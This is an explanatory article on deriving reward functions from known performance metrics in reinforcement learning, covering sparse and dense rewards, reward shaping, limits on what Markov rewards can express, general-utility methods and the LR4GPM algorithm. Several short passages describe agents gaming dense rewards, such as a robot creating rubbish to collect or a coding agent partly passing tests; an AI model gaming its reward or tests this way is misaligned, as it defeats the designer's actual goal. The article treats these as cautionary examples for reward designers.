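# Learning a reward function from a known performance metric in reinforcement learning

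## Reinforcement learning, reward functions and performance metrics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards actions that lead to more reward. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to backgammon, Go, helicopter flight, driving and, more recently, language models.

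Research environments usually have a built-in reward. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in applications, a reward is often missing or hard to specify. People tend to have a way of scoring the finished result instead, such as a success rate, an energy-efficiency figure or a competition formula. An engineer then usually writes a reward by hand and hopes that an agent trained on it will score well. Alternatively, an algorithm can fit or search for the reward, using the known score as a guide.

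### States, policies and returns

Suppose a robot delivers twenty parcels per shift, and its operator judges it only by how many arrive on time. The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next: the robot's position, its battery charge, the parcels aboard and the time of day. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as turning left, handing over a parcel or going back to recharge. A *policy*, written π, is the robot's rule for choosing actions. It may be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. One shift produces a *trajectory*, written τ, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The number of steps in a trajectory is the *horizon*, H.

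The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define by its states and actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward function r(s, a) that gives a number for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, with no memory of how the agent got there. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later ones counting for less:

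G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains by reaching the goal sooner. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. For a robot, being fully charged at nine in the morning has a higher value than being on the far side of town with a flat battery. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

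Some algorithms estimate Q and pick the action with the highest estimate. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. The algorithm runs the policy, collects trajectories, estimates an advantage for each action in them, and moves θ in the direction

A(s, a) ∇θ log π(a|s),

which raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the estimate of the advantage is the return that followed the action minus a baseline. It is a noisy estimate: a good left turn early in a bad shift takes its share of the blame. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by learning a value function alongside the policy. All of these calculations start from r, so a poor choice of reward affects every one of them.

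### The two jobs of a reward

A reward must both define correct behaviour and guide the agent during training. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) opens with this distinction. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Jonathan Sorg and describes the guidance as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task efficiently. Abel and colleagues picture a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who only maximises reward. Alice has to find a reward that will get Bob to do the task, and the right choice depends partly on what Bob can perceive and represent.

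In the delivery example, a reward of 1 for each parcel that arrives on time defines the operator's task exactly, but it is close to useless as a guide at first because an untrained robot that wanders the streets may go for weeks without a delivery. A reward for every metre travelled towards the next address gives the robot feedback from the first minute, but it defines a different task, in which the robot can collect a lot of reward by repeatedly driving towards a door and backing away.

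### Why sparse rewards are slow

A *sparse* reward is zero on almost all steps, while a *dense* reward gives information on most of them. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguishes two difficulties with sparse rewards. First, until the agent happens to receive a non-zero reward, it has nothing to learn from and keeps acting as before. Second, when a reward arrives at the end of a long sequence, it is hard to tell which actions led to it.

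The first difficulty grows quickly with the length of the task. If a task has n stages and the agent passes each with probability p, it completes all of them with probability pⁿ. With twenty stages and a 50% chance of passing each, the agent succeeds in about one run in a million. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows that when only the final outcome is rewarded, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). At a 50% chance per stage, ten extra stages make the ratio 32 times smaller. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a single success took more than 12 million samples.

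Language-model training shows the same effect in a form that is easy to calculate. A common policy gradient method, group-relative policy optimisation, runs the model several times on one task and computes each run's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure and every run fails, all the advantages are zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when every run succeeds. For groups of n runs that succeed independently with probability p, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the chance of a useful group as

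1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When the success rate is 5%, 34% of groups of eight runs provide a learning signal, compared with 81% of groups of 32. The signal in small groups is also erratic. If one of eight runs succeeds, it receives an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure receives about −0.4, so a single lucky run dominates the update.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that stalled in this way. The 14-billion-parameter model was learning to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench collection. Changes to the algorithm prevented the run from collapsing, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the mean reward after 146 steps was 0.18, slightly lower than at step 16. The run also had the second difficulty, since each attempt involved about ten commands and the final reward did not show which had mattered.

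Researchers disagree about how far this counts against sparse rewards. Pu and colleagues think others have mistaken too little exploration for a limit of the method. They kept an all-or-nothing reward and the hardest tasks, used larger groups of attempts, and penalised drift from the original model. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the top of the public leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, in February 2026. The same principles raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on a checked subset of SWE-bench by 16.6 points. However, the approach needs some successes to reinforce. By their rule of thumb, for four in five groups to be useful, a task with a 5% success rate needs groups of about 32 attempts, and a task with a one-in-a-million success rate needs groups of about 1.6 million.

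### How dense rewards mislead

The obvious response is to reward progress, but the danger is that the agent collects the rewards without making any. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Devidze repeats an example from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for collecting rubbish and so makes more rubbish to collect.

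Similar problems occur in current practice. Rewarding a coding agent for the fraction of tests it passes distinguishes between failed attempts, and so provides a gradient where a pass-or-fail reward provides none. Pu and colleagues avoid this reward because a program can pass some tests with an approach that will never pass them all. Fu and colleagues find a related bias in rewards for intermediate results in long reasoning. A run that collects many of these results but never reaches the answer can earn more than a run that reaches it by a different route. They correct this by crediting a successful run with every intermediate result, including those it skipped, so that no run can score higher than a successful one. This requires a reference solution for each task, which a designer who has only a score may not have.

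There is a general way of adding guidance without changing which policy is best. In *potential-based reward shaping* the designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Take γ = 1 and let the robot's potential be minus its distance from the next address. Driving ten metres closer earns 10, backing away costs 10, and the loop that paid so well before now pays nothing. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel except for the potentials at the two ends. The guarantee has a price in prior knowledge. As Devidze notes, shaping is most informative when Φ matches the optimal value function, which the designer would know only after more or less solving the problem. It also preserves the optimum of an existing reward, and so presupposes that somebody has already written one that defines the task correctly.

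Dense rewards do not ensure learning either. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used a simple graph-search problem to test several methods meant for cases where every run fails, including dense rewards. All of them failed, but mixing easier examples into the training data worked without any change to the algorithm.

### Reward engineering and performance metrics

*Reward engineering* is the work of writing and adjusting a reward function by hand, usually by trial and error. For example, a typical reward for the simulated two-legged walker that many laboratories use as a test combines bonuses for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for motor effort, each weighted by hand. Buffet and colleagues compare reward engineering to programming the desired behaviour. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) treats it as a design problem in its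 own right and lists common failures, including rewards that are too sparse and rewards that track the wrong thing.

A *performance metric*, written J, is the known score by which people judge a trained policy. It may depend on a whole trajectory or on many, and it need not break down into steps. Qian and colleagues collect examples from several industries:

- Data-centre operators watch power usage effectiveness, the energy a site consumes divided by the energy that reaches its computers.
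- Investors use the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.
- Advertisers look at cost per action, the money spent for each purchase or sign-up.

All of these metrics are ratios computed over a period. A single trade has no standard deviation, and an hour of advertising in which nobody buys has no finite cost per action, so there is no obvious reward to give the agent at each step.

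Computer networks allow a direct comparison between a metric and the reward an engineer wrote to serve it. The score in Qian and colleagues' network experiments is

log(throughput) − δ log(delay),

where throughput is the rate at which data arrive, delay is the average time a packet spends in transit, and δ, which they set to 1, fixes the balance between them. The simulator they used, Iroko, has a hand-written reward that runs

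Σ bwᵢ/bw_max − ω(qᵢ/q_max)² − std.

The reward function rewards each host's share of the maximum bandwidth, subtracts a penalty for the length of its queue, and subtracts the standard deviation of the bandwidth across hosts. Bandwidth and queue length are *proxies*, quantities that the agent optimises in place of throughput and delay, which do not appear in the function. The last term encourages fairness between hosts, which the metric does not measure, and someone has to tune the weight ω.

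A driving competition at the 2020 conference on distributed artificial intelligence, DAI, supplied a more elaborate metric. On the road layout that Qian and colleagues studied, the score was

0.4 · A(1 − B/B_max) + 0.1 · (1 − C/W) + 0.5 · D/L.

Here A is the share of missions the car completes without a serious infraction such as a crash, B the average time it takes, C its average distance from the centre of the lane, and D the average distance it covers along the route. B_max is the time limit, W half the width of the road and L the length of the route. A car that completes 90% of its missions in half the permitted time, averages a fifth of W from the centre and covers 95% of the route scores 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.475, or about 0.74. The first term multiplies a success rate by an average time, and both can be calculated only after the car has driven several times. The organisers also provided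 a default reward for training, but it led to poor scores, and many entrants worked on writing a better one. Qian and colleagues fit such metrics into one general form, which scores each trajectory, averages the scores and turns the averages into a single number.

### Neighbouring problems

Other methods learn rewards from different inputs. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an expert demonstrates a task, such as driving a car or flying a helicopter, and the algorithm looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Many rewards meet this condition. Buffet and colleagues point out that a constant reward makes every policy optimal. These methods therefore need a further principle to choose between candidates. In *preference learning*, a person compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and the algorithm fits a reward that agrees with these choices. Developers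 of language models use this method to train on human feedback.

A performance metric gives different information from demonstrations or preferences. The designer can use it to score any policy, as often as they can run one, without an expert or a judge. However, it contains no examples of good behaviour, and a high score does not identify which actions produced it. Where the metric applies to single trajectories, the designer can also rank trajectories by their scores, so some methods borrow from preference learning.

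In a third related problem, which is easier to confuse with learning from a metric, the reward for each step is known but slow to compute. Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022), in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to modify molecules and to reduce the drag on an aerofoil. Evaluating one molecule took seconds to minutes of quantum-chemical calculation, too long to repeat at every training step. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the result and used its predictions as the reward. To keep the network accurate on the states the agent visited, they ran the true calculation on a small sample of them. This works because every state has a true value for the network to learn, and they state that the method is poorly suited to sparse or delayed rewards. The delivery robot's operator has only a count at the end of the shift, with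 no true value for an individual action such as a left turn.

### Imitating the metric or serving the learner

Attempts to derive a *learned reward*, written r̂, from such a count follow two ideas. One is imitation, in which the algorithm adjusts r̂ until the returns it assigns match the metric's scores. The smaller the error, the more successful the imitation. For the robot, a good r̂ of this kind would add up over a shift to roughly the number of parcels on time, and would spread that total over the steps in a way the agent can learn from.

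The other idea does not require the reward to resemble the performance metric. In the optimal reward problem, as Singh and colleagues called it, the best reward is the one that leads a given learner to the highest score on the designer's criterion. Suppose the robot discounts the future so steeply that late parcels at four have no effect on whether it learns to recharge at noon. Rewarding it for recharging at noon could then raise the operator's count, even though recharging is not part of that count. According to Qian and colleagues, Sorg and others showed that replacing the designer's reward can be worthwhile even when that reward is known, because the agent has limits, such as the range of policies it can represent. A learner without those limits would not need a different reward, so the optimal reward depends on the learner as well as the task.

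Qian and colleagues draw on both ideas. Their algorithm fits a reward to the metric, but only closely enough to improve the current policy, and they describe the result as a generalisation of optimal reward design. The difference between imitating and optimal rewards matters most for the amount of training required. An imitating reward can be fitted to existing trajectories, whereas the direct test of an optimal reward is to train an agent on it and measure the agent's performance on the metric, which requires a training run for each candidate.

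## Which performance metrics a reward function can express

Qian and colleagues write performance metrics in one general form:

J(π) = ρ(E[ν(τ)]).

The trajectory evaluation ν scores a whole trajectory τ with a number or a list of numbers. The expectation E averages these scores over the trajectories that the policy π produces, and the aggregation function ρ turns the averages into one score, J. The designer wants the policy with the highest J but has no reward for the individual steps.

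For the delivery robot, ν counts the parcels that arrive on time in one shift, and ρ leaves the average unchanged. In the driving competition, ν records one run's values for the four quantities in the scoring formula, and the formula itself is ρ. Qian and colleagues need ρ to be differentiable, but ν can be as crude as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Several familiar objectives fit the form, with G standing for the return:

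| Objective | ν(τ) | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard return | G | leaves the average unchanged |
| Risk-sensitive return | exp(βG) | (1/β) log x |
| Utility of several totals | u(total for each objective) | leaves the average unchanged |
| Fairness between users | each user's total | a function that favours balance, such as the smallest average |
| Mean minus twice the variance | G and G² | x₁ − 2(x₂ − x₁²) |

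In the risk-sensitive case, β sets the attitude to risk, and a negative β gives bad runs more weight. At β = −1, a policy that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability scores about 0.7, while one that always returns 5 scores 5. A utility function u combines several objectives, such as speed and safety, within each run. The fairness objective averages each user's total over many runs before comparing users, so good service in one run can make up for bad service in another.

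### Three senses of "known"

Qian and colleagues assume that the designer knows the metric's formula. For example, an investor who knows the formula for the Sharpe ratio can calculate how much a slightly higher mean return would raise the ratio and use the result in training.

Sometimes the designer can only query the score. A competition server might accept a policy and return a number without revealing how it was calculated, or the number might come from a simulator too complicated to differentiate.

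In other cases, only recorded scores exist. A hospital knows which past patients recovered, but it cannot try a new treatment policy just to find out its score. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies this kind of data, with one outcome label per trajectory. In its most general setting, the learner knows the rule that combines step rewards into an outcome but never observes the step rewards. Knowing the rule may not help much. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, the number of trajectories needed can double with each extra step.

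### The reward hypothesis

Whether a suitable reward exists is a separate question from how the designer accesses the score. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines a claim by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton that a suitable reward always exists. According to this *reward hypothesis*, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

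A reward function can easily express a metric if the reward only has to be highest for the policy with the highest metric. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that such a reward exists whenever the best policy is deterministic and needs no memory. For example, the designer could give a reward of 1 for each action that this policy would choose and 0 for any other. But the designer would already need to know the policy to write this reward, so Skalse and Abate ask for a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the metric. Training in complex environments rarely reaches the best policy, and a reward that only identifies the best policy may rank a bad policy above a good one.

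Abel and colleagues considered three ways a designer might state a task for a learner: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward expresses. In one XOR-like task, there are two states with the same two actions, and the designer accepts any policy that chooses different actions in the two states. Two policies qualify. If both earn the maximum reward, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies, which repeat an action, also earn the maximum. Similarly, if the task is to keep moving in any one direction across a grid, no reward based on position alone ranks the four policies that do this above all the others.

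Abel and colleagues also devised an algorithm that tests whether a suitable reward exists in a given environment. It starts from a set of acceptable policies and calculates how often each state is visited, both for those policies and for every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. It then looks for a reward under which the acceptable policies earn more than the others. This search is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time, and the algorithm reports failure if there is no solution. The researchers ran it on 200 random tasks per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

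Whether a reward function can express a metric can also depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be *able* to return to where it started. In one environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the others, but they need a new list for a new environment. A designer who uses the same metric for many road layouts may therefore need more than one reward to match it.

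### The conditions for a reward to exist

Bowling and colleagues asked which preferences a reward can represent. They consider preferences between probability distributions over histories, such as the range of shifts a robot's policy might produce. A Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility theory.

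- *Completeness*: of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other. The designer may be indifferent but may not have no view.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
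- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends on the step, but may not reverse it.

When all five hold, there are a reward r and a discount factor γ, which can vary from step to step, such that a history consisting of step t followed by the history h has the value

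u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The XOR task violates the last condition because Alice's preference in the second state depends on the action taken in the first. She prefers action 2 after action 1, and action 1 after action 2.

A performance metric gives every policy a number, so its ranking automatically meets the conditions of completeness and transitivity. If ρ is continuous, the ranking also meets the continuity condition, because a mixture's score moves without jumps from one policy's score to the other's as the proportions change. A hard constraint can break the continuity condition. Suppose the operator disqualifies any policy that ever causes a collision. Policy A delivers 20 parcels and policy B delivers 15, both without collisions, while policy C delivers 25 but sometimes hits something. B ranks between A and C, but no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A alone ranks above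 B, and a mixture with even a tiny share of C ranks below B because it causes some collisions.

For a metric with continuous ρ, the remaining conditions are independence and temporal γ-indifference. If only temporal γ-indifference fails, the cause is how ν scores a trajectory, and a reward that depends on history can fix the problem. If independence fails, the cause is ρ, and no reward can fix the problem.

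### Scores that do not add up over the steps

Many trajectory scores are not sums. A route through a computer network, for instance, is only as fast as its slowest link, so its score is a minimum. The remedy is to pay the agent, at each step, the change in the score so far:

r_t = ν(steps up to t) − ν(steps up to t − 1).

If a route's links have speeds of 8, 5, 9 and 3, the minimum so far is 8, 5, 5 and 3. Each reward is the change in this minimum, starting from 0, so the rewards are 8, −3, 0 and −2, which add up to the correct score of 3. Bowling and colleagues note that a reward of this form exists whenever the four axioms of expected utility hold. Its weakness is that it can depend on everything that has happened. The reward of −3 on the second link depends on the speed of the first, so the agent's state must include some record of the past.

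Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much of the past the state must include when the score is a function of known step-by-step quantities. Storing every past value always works, but the state then grows with the length of the trajectory, and a few numbers are often enough. A minimum or a product needs only its running value, and a Sharpe ratio calculated over the steps of one trajectory needs the mean so far, the mean of the squares and the number of steps. With these numbers added to the state, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected score for every policy, so any standard algorithm can maximise it.

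The record also matters for choosing actions, as a version of their two-step example shows. The agent first receives 1 or −1 at random. It then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. The score is the smaller of the two numbers received. If the first number is 1, the gamble gives an average score of 0.7 and the certain 0 gives a score of 0, so the agent should gamble. If the first number is −1, the gamble gives an average score of −1.1 and the certain 0 gives −1, so the agent should take the certain 0. An agent that does not remember the first number cannot make the better choice in both cases.

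Risk-sensitive utilities of the return work in the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot turn a given return into its logarithm, its exponential or any other standard risk-averse utility. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories alike have returns that can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A reward function can express these utilities once the state includes the reward accumulated so far. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a policy based on the current state and accumulated reward can reproduce the relevant behaviour of any policy based on the full history. The outer function (1/β) log x in the risk-sensitive objective does not prevent this, because it changes only the scale of the average and, for negative β, its direction, which can be corrected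 by flipping the sign of the trajectory score.

### Metrics that are nonlinear across trajectories

A *mixture* of two policies picks one of them at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. Its expected return under any reward r is the weighted average of theirs:

J_r(mixture) = p·J_r(A) + (1 − p)·J_r(B),

where p is the probability of picking A. This is true even of a reward that depends on the entire history, since each run still comes from either A or B. Consequently, no reward can rank a mixture above both of its ingredients, or below both. A metric with a nonlinear ρ can do either.

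Suppose policy A serves only the first of two users, with average scores of (1, 0), and policy B serves only the second, with (0, 1). The metric is the smaller of the two averages. A and B each score 0, while an even mixture has averages of (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.5. A scalar reward that gives one policy a higher return than the other ranks that policy above the mixture. If A and B have the same return, so does the mixture, and a learner that has found A can't increase its return by switching to the mixture. The metric violates independence because A and B are equally good, so replacing half of B with A should make no difference, but it raises the score from 0 to 0.5.

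Skalse and Abate prove that when a metric combines the expected returns of several reward functions, a scalar Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if some fixed weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking. Except in degenerate cases, such as when the same user is worst off under every policy, this rules out maximising the worst of several objectives, giving one objective absolute priority over another, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold. They compare the result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a group's welfare must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

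Thresholds on probabilities are also hard to express with a reward function. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One example is to make a certain trajectory happen at least half the time, with no credit for doing so more often. Any function that scores individual trajectories would have to give the desired one a higher score, and would then favour policies that always produce it.

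A mixture of two policies can also rank below both of them. Suppose policy A always returns 1, policy B always returns 3, and the metric is the mean return minus twice its variance. Neither policy's return varies, so they score 1 and 3. An even mixture has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so it scores 0. Any reward function would have to rank the mixture between A and B.

In this case, the plain return at least identifies the right winner, and it may be easier to learn from than the metric. If the learner chooses B with probability p and A otherwise, the metric is

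1 − 6p + 8p².

As p rises from 0, the metric falls from 1 to about −0.1 before it climbs to 3. A learner that starts at A and improves the metric in small steps would stay there. The expected return rises steadily from 1 to 3, so the same learner would reach B if it trained on the return.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss a variance penalty, but attribute the difficulty to missing memory. In their example, the agent randomly receives 0 or 1, then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first payment, which requires remembering it. They suggest adding that payment to the state. The agent can then follow the best policy, but a reward still cannot reproduce the full ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. In the example with returns of 1 and 3, B is better than A,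 yet replacing A with B half the time lowers the score from 1 to 0.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy can depend on whether returns are averaged before or after a nonlinear function is applied. Its example is a small problem with two objectives, scored by adding the logarithms of the two returns. When the logarithms are applied to the average returns, the best policy is an even mixture of two extreme actions. It scores log 25, compared with log 16 for a compromise action and log 9 for either extreme. When the logarithms are applied to each run before averaging, the mixture scores only log 9 and the compromise is best. No weighted sum of the objectives selects the compromise.

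The line between the two problems depends on where a trajectory ends, which the designer can partly choose. If the operator treats thirty shifts as one long trajectory, the smaller of the two users' monthly totals is a trajectory score, and a reward with memory can express it. The robot could then learn to alternate between users. However, the same amount of driving would provide only a thirtieth as many scored trajectories, each thirty times as long.

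### The case for scalar reward

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. In a passage quoted in a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), they say that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities. They accept that multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods exist, but regard them as solutions to special cases and prefer one general method.

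A scalar reward can express weighted combinations of averages. It can also express risk-averse utilities of the return, provided that the reward can depend on what the agent has accumulated so far. No scalar reward can match the smaller of two averages or a penalty on variance.

A defender of scalar reward could reply that such metrics are unreasonable, and Subramani and colleagues ask whether reasonable objectives ever violate the axioms. The reply is persuasive against the variance penalty, which ranks the mixture of A and B below a certain return of 1 even though the mixture always returns either 1 or 3. An investor who cared only about final wealth would have no reason to agree with that ranking. The reply is much weaker against the fairness metric, since an operator who owes a service to both users has a good reason to prefer the mixture to neglecting one of them entirely.

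Another defence is to let the reward change during training. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study goals that are convex functions of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. They prove that, in general, no fixed reward can express these goals. They recast the problem as a game in which one player sets the reward and the other learns a policy for it, and show that many existing algorithms are versions of this game. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a scalar reward.

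### Optimising the metric directly

Research on *general utilities* starts from the same idea. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as

λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights. A general utility is any function f(λ), linear or not. Maximising a concave function, or equivalently minimising a convex one, is called *convex reinforcement learning*.

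Policy gradient methods can optimise many such objectives without a fixed reward. For a metric of the form ρ(E[ν(τ)]), the chain rule gives the direction of improvement as

Σᵢ (∂ρ/∂xᵢ) ∇E[νᵢ(τ)].

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the trajectory scores, and the algorithm recalculates the weights as the policy changes. Skalse and Abate propose such an actor-critic method for any differentiable combination of objectives, including a smoothed minimum.

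The driving score shows why the weights have to change. Its first term is 0.4 · A(1 − B/B_max), where A is the completion rate and B/B_max is the share of the permitted time that the car uses. If the car takes half the permitted time and completes only 10% of its missions, raising the completion rate by one percentage point adds 0.002 to the score, while saving 1% of the permitted time adds 0.0004. If it completes 90% in the same time, the extra completions still add 0.002, but the time saving adds 0.0036. The time saving is therefore worth a fifth as much as the extra completions in the first case and nearly twice as much in the second.

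When the metric is the smaller of two averages, the reward puts all its weight on the user who is currently worse off. A learner that fully optimises each new reward moves from A to B and back, and every policy it visits scores 0. An even mixture of those policies scores 0.5. Guarantees in this field therefore commonly apply to a mixture of the policies found during training, as in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). A designer who wants to deploy a single policy needs a guarantee for the last policy found, which *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) pursues for problems with constraints.

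These methods work best when the utility is concave. According to *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Maximising a concave function over such a shape is a convex problem, so any local maximum is also a global one, even though the problem is generally not convex in terms of the policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this *hidden convexity*. Searching over occupancy measures is impractical when there are many states, so algorithms usually adjust the policy and rely on hidden convexity for their guarantees. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that one such method converges to the global optimum.

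This theory does not cover the mean minus twice the variance. That metric is convex in the averages, so the score dips between A and B. A threshold is difficult because the score is flat on either side of it, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

Kim and colleagues' method, AETDICE, handles scores that are nonlinear both within and across trajectories. It adds the accumulated reward to the state to handle the nonlinearity within a trajectory, then uses convex optimisation over the visit frequencies to handle the aggregation across trajectories. It learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The aggregation must be concave, but the trajectory score only has to be smooth. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends general utilities to agents that train before anyone has specified the objective.

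Optimising the exact metric does not guarantee better results on new data. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to trade 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. One group maximised the exact Sharpe ratio of each trajectory, and the other used an established step-by-step approximation as its reward. In the training years, the first group averaged a ratio of 13.3 and the second 10.5. Both groups had overfitted to those years, and in later test years their averages were 0.51 and 0.53 respectively, with no significant difference.

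The direct methods also need more information than a score. AETDICE starts from known rewards for each objective at each step, and Nägele and colleagues start from a known sequence of values, such as daily investment returns. A judge who only labels whole runs as successes or failures supplies neither. Subramani and colleagues prove that a list of rewards, combined by an outer function, can express any metric that depends only on a policy's occupancy measure. The list may need as many reward functions as there are possible transitions. Qian and colleagues make this approach practical by learning a short list of rewards and an approximation of ρ from scored trajectories.

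## Fitting a reward to the metric while training the policy

The most direct way to train on a performance metric is to apply REINFORCE to the score itself. Qian and colleagues tried this, but it needed too many runs and performed poorly. Their alternative, LR4GPM (Learning Rewards for Global Performance Metric), approximates the metric using rewards for individual steps and trains the policy on that approximation.

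The reward and the policy depend on each other. An algorithm can only fit the reward to runs it has seen, and early in training those runs come from a bad policy. A reward that fits them perfectly may be wrong about good runs, and a policy that fully optimises such a reward may be no better than before. LR4GPM therefore alternates between improving the reward a little and improving the policy a little. Fitting the reward before training the policy can provably fail.

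### One round of the algorithm

The learned reward r̂ is a neural network that gives a list of numbers for each step. A second learned function, ρ̂, is a polynomial that turns the average totals of these numbers into an estimate of the metric. LR4GPM begins by filling a *replay buffer*, a store of past trajectories, with runs of a random policy. It then repeats five steps:

1. Draw sets of trajectories from the buffer and score each set on the metric.
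2. Discard the lowest-scoring sets, and adjust r̂ and ρ̂ to predict the scores of the others.
3. Train the policy on r̂ and ρ̂ for a fixed number of updates.
4. Produce several slightly different versions of the policy, test each on the metric and keep the best.
5. Run the chosen policy and add its trajectories to the buffer.

The second step reduces the squared error

L = (1/n) Σₖ [ρ(ν̄ₖ) − ρ̂(R̄ₖ)]²,

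where n is the number of sets, ν̄ₖ is the average trajectory evaluation in set k, and R̄ₖ is the average return in that set according to r̂. The first term is the set's true score and the second is the prediction.

The algorithm scores sets because many metrics have no meaning for a single run. Suppose a set contains twenty runs from the DAI driving competition, ten by a fast car and ten by a careful one. The fast car completes four of its ten missions, takes a tenth of the permitted time on average and covers 90% of the route. The careful car completes all ten, takes 70% of the permitted time and covers the whole route. Both average a fifth of W, half the road's width, from the centre of the lane. With the competition's weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the scores are:

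| Runs | Completion × time saved | Lane position | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast car | 0.4 · 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.144 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.674 |
| Careful car | 0.4 · 1 · 0.3 = 0.120 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
| All twenty | 0.4 · 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.168 | 0.08 | 0.475 | 0.723 |

For lane position and distance, the combined set's score is the average of the two cars' scores. The first term is nonlinear because it multiplies two averages, and in this example it makes the combined set score higher than either car. A single scalar reward cannot rank a mixture of two policies above both of them, so LR4GPM learns several rewards and a function to combine them.

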